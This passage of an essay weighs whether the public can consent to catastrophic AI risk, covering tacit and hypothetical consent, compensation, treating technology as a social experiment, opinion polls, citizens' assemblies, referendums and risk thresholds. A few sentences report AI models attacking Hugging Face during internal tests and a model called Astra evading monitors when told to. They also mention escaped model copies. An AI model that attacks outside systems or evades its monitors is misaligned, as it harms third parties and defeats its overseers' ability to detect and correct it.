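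*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical society where people can veto individual actions by AI. A strong taboo stops artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, from doing anything that affects a person who hasn't agreed in advance. Narrower systems, such as social media algorithms, are exempt. This rule could prevent many everyday harms, but only if the AI obeys it. Tom would still have no say over whether a company should build a system that might stop obeying.

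### Substitutes for asking everyone

Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale) also affects people who can't opt out, and Häggström thinks it may be the closest analogy to very capable AI. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2015) assesses explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to geoengineering.

People give implied or tacit consent through their behaviour. A diner who orders a meal, for example, has agreed to pay without saying so. But an act expresses consent only if the person knows it will count that way and could have refused without undue hardship. This weakens the argument that people who use AI have tacitly accepted the risks of developing it, because most people who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email have no idea that anyone might treat this as approval of the next training run.

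Tom doesn't use AI at all, so he could only be said to consent by staying in a society that builds it. David Hume mocked a similar argument about obedience to governments in 1748. He compared it to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on board, although others carried him onto the ship asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A worldwide risk is worse, because Tom can't escape it even by leaving his society.

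Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, which makes sense because the victim can't be asked and nearly everyone wants to survive. Tom could be asked about AI, but nobody has asked him, and reasonable people disagree much more about AI than about survival. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. A company can't decide which of them to follow by asking what a reasonable person would accept.

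Compensation works for many ordinary risks, as when a factory floods a field and pays the farmer, but an AI company couldn't compensate people it had killed. It would have to pay them for the risk in advance. American regulators value safety rules at very roughly $10 million for each death they prevent. At that rate, a company that exposed everyone to a 1% chance of death would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, about seven times the world's annual economic output. This figure is crude, partly because the usual methods would give a far lower value per death in most other countries. Even so, no AI developer could pay a hundredth of it. Payment also wouldn't be the same as consent, because people who can't refuse the risk haven't agreed to a price.

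Hansson has suggested a more practical test. Imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving comes close to passing, because you and I endanger each other when we drive and we both get to work. AI development currently does worse, because a few companies endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them, and the companies' investors get a far larger share of the profits than those people do. It might pass if companies could show that the risk was low, that everyone got a real share of the benefits, such as cheap new medicines, and that the people at risk could change the rules.

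Consent by representatives comes closest to actual permission. Citizens let legislators accept many risks for them, from nuclear power stations to higher speed limits. According to Faden and Beauchamp, a patient can also give informed consent to letting a doctor make all later decisions. But few voters have knowingly given anyone the power to accept a chance of human extinction. Häggström thinks legitimate consent to the AI companies' plans would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood that risk. In August 2025, he wrote that he saw neither.

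Elected politicians may not be the ones deciding how much AI risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are setting the limits in place of democratic deliberation. California's law is only a partial exception, because it defines catastrophic risk but doesn't say how much of it a developer may accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to set these limits as an unsolved problem and includes affected members of the public among those who should help solve it.

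A legislature also can't consent on behalf of foreigners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced AI may change society so profoundly that it needs democratic consent, and that legitimacy becomes a problem when one company or country makes decisions that could affect all of humanity. An American-led project with several democratic allies would raise fewer concerns on this view, but it would still exclude most of the world's people.

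### Children and people not yet born

Roughly three in ten people alive today are under 18. They can't vote, and nobody can ask future generations for their consent. The table shows what both groups would be owed under each substitute for consent.

| Substitute | Children | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit consent | Protection from anyone who treats a child's use of AI as permission | Nothing, since they do nothing that could count as consent |
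| Hypothetical consent | A decision they could accept as adults | A decision they could accept whichever generation they belonged to |
| Compensation | Money in trust, if they survive | A fund for lasting damage, but no possible payment for extinction |
| Fair exchange of risks | Extra benefits or protection, since they endanger nobody with AI themselves | A fair share of AI's benefits, since they can impose no risk on us |
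| Representatives | Parents or a guardian who must put the child's interests first | An official who speaks for them, ideally with some power to delay a decision |

Parents can agree to an operation that a child needs, but under research ethics rules they can usually accept only small risks if the child has nothing to gain. AI could benefit children greatly, because they would live with it the longest. But they also have the most years to lose, so a parent who shares Aaronson's 2% limit should hesitate before applying it to a six-year-old.

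Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but can't stop them. A similar office for AI could at least force a government to explain publicly why it had accepted a risk for people who can't object.

If humanity died out, later generations would never exist, and it is also unclear whether anyone can wrong a person who never exists. This is less of a problem for lasting damage that people would be born into, such as a permanent dictatorship. Häggström avoids relying on future people by asking why anyone should argue about them when AI might, by 2030, kill everyone now alive.

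### Technology as an experiment on society

In a 1983 textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation, because nobody fully knows what a new product will do until people live with it. They thought those people deserve protection similar to that given to patients in a drug trial. For cases where engineers can't identify everyone affected, Martin and Schinzinger proposed two conditions. The information a rational person would need must be widely available in an understandable form, and a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure must consent for them.

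Van de Poel finds both conditions inadequate. The necessary information may not exist, and it is unclear whether the representatives must be unanimous. If they must be, any one of them can block everything. If a majority is enough, he doubts the result is still informed consent.

Van de Poel keeps the idea of an experiment but changes what would make it acceptable. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but nuclear waste storage still is after 50 years of nuclear power, because the waste must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. He takes the duties in three codes of research ethics, sorts them under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly, and rewrites them as 16 conditions for new technology.

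Van de Poel replaces each person's consent with democratic approval. Because a majority could sacrifice a minority, he adds that people should be informed about the experiment, influence how it runs and be able to withdraw. Risks and benefits should be fairly distributed, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and people should be compensated for any harm that can't be reversed.

Mollen cites critics who reply that this makes the word "experiment" too broad to be useful. They have a point, since a company that releases a chatbot to make money may not be trying to learn anything. But *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that generative AI is constantly experimenting on people without the institutional checks that medicine has. Whatever we call the practice, it is fair to ask whether someone can contain and stop it.

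### Contain, scale up slowly, watch and stop

Van de Poel's conditions assume that the experiment begins when a technology enters society. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so outsiders were exposed before there was a product for them to accept or refuse. To approve the experiment, a democratic body would therefore have to examine a company's containment measures before dangerous tests began, and possibly before training.

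Scaling up slowly means exposing a few people first and learning from what goes wrong. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) apply this to schools in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*. Researchers would first ask teachers and others what effects they expect, then run small controlled tests, and only then try the system in ordinary classrooms. The rules would become stricter as the software took over more of the teacher's decisions. If an AI tutor made children worse at arithmetic, a small test would probably reveal it before a whole country adopted the software.

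Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies first. This can limit misuse, and it gives defenders time to fix flaws. It works less well against loss of control, because a system that can copy itself might need only one opportunity. A company that releases a new model every six weeks also has little time to learn from one release before the next.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Van de Poel warns that forecasting can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet, and Mollen suggests that fears about superintelligence may belong in the same group. They may be right about the odds, but developers can't learn from experience how to avoid extinction, so they have to try to predict the danger.

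Monitoring depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing its cause. OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and its monitors can't always catch Astra when researchers tell it to evade them. Mollen adds that researchers outside a laboratory may never find out whom they harmed, in which case they can't compensate those people either.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that anyone can download, or a copy that has escaped. A manufacturer can redesign a faulty toaster, but Mollen says language models can't be changed so easily. An organisation that only pays for access can decide how to use a model or stop using it, but can't fix it. Stopping becomes harder once hospitals and banks depend on the software, which is why van de Poel wants experimenters to avoid committing society to one technology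 too early.

AI development that risks catastrophe cannot meet two of van de Poel's conditions, because nobody can withdraw from the risk and nobody can reverse an extinction or compensate for it. The conditions a developer can still meet should therefore be much stricter than they would be for an AI tutor, though failing the other two doesn't automatically make all AI development wrong.

### Everyday life is risky too

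People impose small risks on one another all the time without asking, so requiring consent for each one would be absurd. Häggström agrees that nobody should need permission to cross a street, even though he thinks crossing one could set off a global catastrophe. He puts the chance as minute, but a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

AI is different because of the size of the risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still argue about how to handle tiny chances of enormous harm. Estimates of AI risk are often much higher than one in a million. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, although respondents were asked about AI advances in general, not the release of one model.

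Risks also add up when companies repeat them. If each new model carried an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be:

0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

If a company and its rivals all accepted a 2% risk of extinction for each model, extinction would soon become more likely than survival. Driving is also risky every day, but elected governments set the rules for it, and road deaths have never threatened to end humanity.

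### Waiting costs lives

Aaronson argues that humanity faces other threats even if nobody builds advanced AI, and that AI might save us from them. Delay could also harm particular people. If a pause delays an AI-developed cancer drug from 2030 to 2035, some patients who never agreed to the pause will die. An opponent of consent requirements can fairly ask why Tom should have a say over AI when those patients have none over the delay.

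The cost of delay is real, but it isn't always greater than the cost of going ahead. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost about six million lives. If the delay also reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would save more lives in expectation than it cost, counting only people alive today:

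6,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075

A delay that achieved nothing would lead to six million deaths with no benefit, so its advocates should explain how companies and governments would use the time. They could also propose exempting narrow AI systems, such as those that only search for drugs.

Most people also see a moral difference between endangering someone and failing to rescue them. A researcher may not test a risky drug on Tom without his knowledge, even if the results would save two strangers. Some philosophers reject this distinction, but even on their view, developers don't automatically get to choose for everyone else. If going ahead and waiting both impose harm without consent, the people exposed to both should have a say in the choice.

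### Somebody else will build it

People may not be safe even if their own country refuses to build advanced AI. If three countries each had an AI project with an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3%. If one of them stopped, the risk would fall to about 2%. The risk might even rise if the other two sped up to take the lead, or if the country that stopped had been the most careful. Amodei makes a similar argument for keeping Anthropic near the front of AI development.

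Amodei could be right, and representatives should consider his argument before they refuse. The argument gives them a reason to grant permission, but it doesn't allow a company to act as if they already had. If Amodei can show that a careful company lowers the total risk, he can ask legislators to authorise its work on conditions such as outside inspection and a duty to stop if its rivals do. Countries can also make their refusals depend on one another's. A legislature that would not give up AI alone might agree to a limit that takes effect only when the other countries with frontier developers have signed it and inspectors can check compliance.

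## Collective consent through polls, deliberation and votes

Legislators who accept a risk on everyone else's behalf need to find out what people would accept, and opinion polls are the cheapest way to do so. Legislators can treat polls as evidence of what the public wants, and campaigners already quote them as such. But people who answer a pollster's questions haven't given a company permission to do what the questions describe.

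### What people told pollsters

The table shortens the questions from six polls. The details come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

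| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Americans | When should anyone develop superintelligence? | 64% not until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down, with very few for a complete stop |
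| Associated Press and NORC | October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | How great is the risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction? | 33% high |
| Naked Science and Russian Field | 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |

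The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the adjective in the question. About half called extinction likely in one poll, and a third called the risk high in another. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These results could be consistent, since someone who puts the chance at 10% might well call it a moderate risk but not a high one.

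Some poll questions are too easy to agree with. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Hardly anyone would say the opposite, and the question left out anything people might have to give up, such as a cheaper product or a lead over China. CBS asked about several goals, and the answers were harder to reconcile. Most Americans wanted to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so a politician could cite the poll in support of either goal. Both goals can be met only if China slows down too or the United States has enough of a lead to spare.

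### When the wording changes the answer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about this pause using three different wordings, and 58–61% supported it. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported 51% support in a similar poll of 2,444 adults by the think tank Rethink Priorities.

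Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000. Elsey and Moss think this more neutral wording may explain the lower figure, but one of YouGov's versions also included a counter-argument and still got 60%. The two organisations also used different online panels, which could account for part of the gap.

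Anyone who wants to use a poll as evidence of consent can test it by asking the question again in words that the other side would accept as fair. If the answer reverses, the poll is weak evidence of consent. Support for the pause passed this test, since supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one on every wording.

Two polls in 2023 gave conflicting results on whether AI would do more good than harm. In January, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities had offered more answers to choose from. A company that cited the April result as public approval would be relying largely on how the question was worded.

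Pollsters can apply the test themselves. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, paid YouGov to survey 1,118 Americans. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The poll also included five versions of the argument that it's better for America to have such AI than for China to have it, and a majority rejected each one. The CBS result on China three years later casts doubt on how robust that finding is. CBS asked about AI in general, and opinions may have changed, but an answer that holds across one sponsor's five wordings may not hold when another sponsor words the question differently.

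A simpler check is to ask people separately whether they support a policy and whether they oppose it, because some people agree with almost any statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey that did this for government regulation to slow AI down. If, say, 60% agreed that they supported it and 50% agreed that they opposed it, at least 10% must have agreed with both statements. It is better to publish the two answers separately, because averaging them would put someone who strongly agreed with both at the midpoint of the scale, next to people with no opinion.

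People who disagree that AI risk should be a priority haven't necessarily consented to the risk, since they may worry more about another problem, such as climate change. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the AI experts' statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and only 23% said that AI would not cause extinction.

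Many respondents may also have had no view until the pollster asked for one. Elsey and Moss worried about collecting such "pseudo-opinions". In their poll, 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and just 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. Attention to AI has grown a great deal since then, but people who have followed the news for a month may still never have considered which trade-offs they would accept.

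### What forty citizens can decide

Deliberation is meant to fix this by giving people time and information. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the survey. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research by Fishkin and colleagues in which average opinions often changed substantially and participants' knowledge measurably increased. A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually write recommendations instead of only answering a questionnaire.

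Most public deliberation on AI seems to have been about everyday uses rather than catastrophe. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan. The organisers compared the participants with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of other news that month.

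A month later, the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne and the University of Geneva held an assembly of 40 randomly selected citizens of French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents, and the members wrote 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main themes were privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Human control is somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk, but a government can't tell from support for it what chance of losing control would be too high.

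With only 40 members, chance can also affect the result. If 24 voted for a proposal and 16 against, the usual margin of error on that 60% would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the wider public might be evenly split.

Ireland offers a better-documented example of a small group influencing a binding decision, though the subject was abortion. In 2016 a polling company recruited 99 citizens to match the population by age, sex, class and region. They met over five weekends, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, and heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, and 17 campaign groups and other organisations. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined their recommendations, and parliament called a referendum on the constitutional ban. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban, and parliament legalised abortion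 that December.

The assembly gave parliament a reason to ask the voters, but parliament and the voters made the decision. The similar percentages also don't prove that the assembly changed public opinion, since the members' final votes don't show what they thought at the start.

Other governments have done less with the results. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A government that calls an assembly on AI should say beforehand what it will do with the recommendations, or members may reasonably suspect that it wants only the appearance of consent.

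*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. This seems right, since forty citizens can decide whether faster medical research justifies a 1% chance of disaster, even though they can't work out whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers. In Britain, a June 2026 report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society. A permanent body would suit AI better than a single event, because an answer from 2025 may be about models that nobody uses by 2027.

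### Who writes the briefing

Members of an assembly know mostly what the organisers tell them, so a briefing can reassure or alarm them even if every sentence in it is true. For example, one packet about a model might begin with the diseases it could help to cure and leave the risk of losing control until page 30, while another packet about the same model might begin with the Hugging Face break-in and include one line on medicine. Hou and colleagues found that extracts about severe dangers made readers more negative about AI's effect on society, so the choice of packet could easily affect the vote.

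The choice of question may matter even more, because it can rule out some answers. "How should society manage AI agents?", for example, assumes that somebody will build them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that people in a deliberative poll still choose among options that the organisers fixed in advance. If those options don't include stopping development, the poll can't show whether people would have chosen it. The paper also notes that the result describes a hypothetical public that has had more information and discussion than the real one.

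Some of these events already involve companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash have joined Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum, which consults the public about AI agents. This doesn't show that they influenced the materials, and companies may be more likely to act on the public's views if they hear them directly. But a forum would be poor evidence of consent if a product's makers helped decide what people read about it, or if it were run entirely by campaigners who expect the product to kill everyone.

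Organisers could ask a developer and a critic each to write the strongest case for their side, let each correct the other's factual errors, and publish both texts before the event. They could also hold two assemblies with briefings from different authors. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be more credible, just as a poll answer is more credible if it stays the same when the question is reworded. Two assemblies would cost twice as much as one, but far less than AI companies spend on a single model.

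### Decisions that bind everyone

Legislation can legally authorise a risk, and it binds people who voted for the losing side. But elections give lawmakers only a vague idea of what the public thinks about AI. Each voter casts a single vote that covers taxes, abortion, prices and AI together, so a Democrat elected in November 2026 can't know how many of her supporters wanted an AI slowdown. Many voters also feel that neither party represents them on AI. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at it.

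A referendum puts one question on its own ballot. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the plant never opened. A public can therefore refuse a technology even after the money has been spent. The margin was fewer than 30,000 votes, though, and one that narrow would be a fragile basis for a decision about AI in either direction.

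Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power shows how much the result of a vote can depend on who drafts the ballot. All three options involved eventually phasing nuclear power out, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. Many voters would probably have asked the question differently. Thirty years later, ten of Sweden's twelve reactors were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements.

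Austria's refusal also didn't bind its neighbours. The Czech Republic later opened a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. Advanced AI poses this problem on a larger scale, since a system that escaped from a company in one country could do damage in every country.

Only an international agreement could come close to covering everyone at risk, and the idea has some public support. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts on who should manage risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. The expert figures are less reliable because the researchers emailed 8,000 people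 to recruit those 120.

A treaty records the consent of governments, some of which have never faced a free election. Governments may also sign a treaty and then break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. An AI treaty could give governments authority to permit or forbid dangerous training runs, but without inspectors, the people it was meant to protect couldn't tell whether governments were obeying it.

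### The demand for strong public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

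The institute published its own poll at the same time. Besides the 64% in the table, it found that 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes everyone who didn't choose the status quo, and some of them may have wanted fast development with a few more rules, or had no opinion. A sponsor that campaigns for a prohibition should be especially careful not to overstate its results, and 64% was already a strong result.

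The statement doesn't define strong buy-in. A single American poll seems too weak a standard, because its result can depend on its wording and Americans are only about 4% of the people who would share the risk. If 64% in one such poll is enough to show that the public is against superintelligence, then 64% in favour next year would presumably count as permission. A more convincing standard would require large majorities in many countries, on questions that both supporters and opponents had approved, and citizens' assemblies that reached the same view after hearing the best arguments against it. Legislatures would then have to give formal permission and be able to withdraw it.

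How a company gained the public's support would also matter, because a majority won through false reassurance wouldn't be informed, however large it was. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz's collection of the debate, includes a recollection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He recalls hearing people there argue that the company had to win the public over to artificial general intelligence, because angry people might otherwise stop it.

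Critics think the demand is impractical or even harmful. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met both conditions. Probably very few have, and a rule like this would have delayed many useful inventions. But the statement covers only superintelligence, and nobody expected the mobile phone to cause human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense.

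Dean Ball, a policy writer, has a stronger objection. He argues that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. A prohibition would therefore need a global body powerful enough to stop everyone, which would itself be dangerous. He also doubts that safety research could continue under a ban that lasts until somebody proves the technology safe, since researchers may need to build advanced systems to study them.

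Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, replies that these aren't the only two choices, and another commenter notes that countries already ban unsafe technologies without an all-powerful world government. Tegmark points out that people could rightly call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball rightly answers that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. An inspector can see a child in a factory, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The signatories have a good case for refusing permission now, but they should still tell the public who would enforce the refusal, and voters might support a prohibition less once they knew.

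### How much risk would people accept?

Asking the public to accept a risk requires saying how large it is, and setting a limit requires choosing a number. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable limits from people's behaviour. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else, such as an electricity company, imposes them. By that ratio, a mountaineer who accepts a 1% chance of dying on an expedition might object to a factory that exposed her to a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 for a similar benefit.

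The exact ratio is doubtful, because other researchers got different results from similar data. Starr's method also assumes that people approve of the risks they live with. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly in the 1970s, most wanted many everyday risks to be lower. The difference between chosen and imposed risks is better supported, and catastrophic AI risk is clearly imposed.

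Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely shouldn't exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. For British nuclear plants, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

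Suppose again that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is about 0.07% a year if the danger stays constant. If everyone dies, each person's risk of death equals the chance of the event, so we can compare this with the nuclear limits:

0.0007 / 0.0001 = 7

0.0007 / 0.000001 = 700

The risk would be seven times the level that British regulators call unacceptable and 700 times the level they call broadly acceptable. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is a guess and the nuclear limits apply to a single plant. It probably makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it is, since most people would want a stricter limit for something that could kill everybody at once.

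*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and says developers should consult the public when they set it. In practice, developers set it implicitly through the precautions they choose, and outsiders mostly can't work out what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 7% on risk tolerance. The developer had described which abilities would be dangerous but had never stated the greatest chance of harm it would accept.

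Researchers could ask people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would tolerate, but the answers would be hard to interpret. If 60 people out of 100 answered zero, 30 answered 1% and ten answered 50%, the mean would be 5.3% and the median would be zero. A company could then announce that the public tolerates a risk of about 5% on average, even though most people had refused any risk.

Those 60 zeros could also mean different things. One person might reject the whole idea of trading lives for technology, another might think zero risk is achievable, and a third might have found the question absurd. The answers would also depend on what people expected in return. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a 2% risk for a good chance of a treatment, but no risk for a better chatbot. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately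 likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years, so "a 1% chance" is ambiguous unless the question gives a time period.

Many people also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, as the electric-shock experiment suggests. It might work better to describe two or three complete plans, each with its benefits, estimated risk and the period covered, and ask people to choose one or reject them all. A separate group could see the same plans with a 1% risk written as 10 in 1,000. If the second group reversed the first group's choices, nobody should use either result to set a limit.
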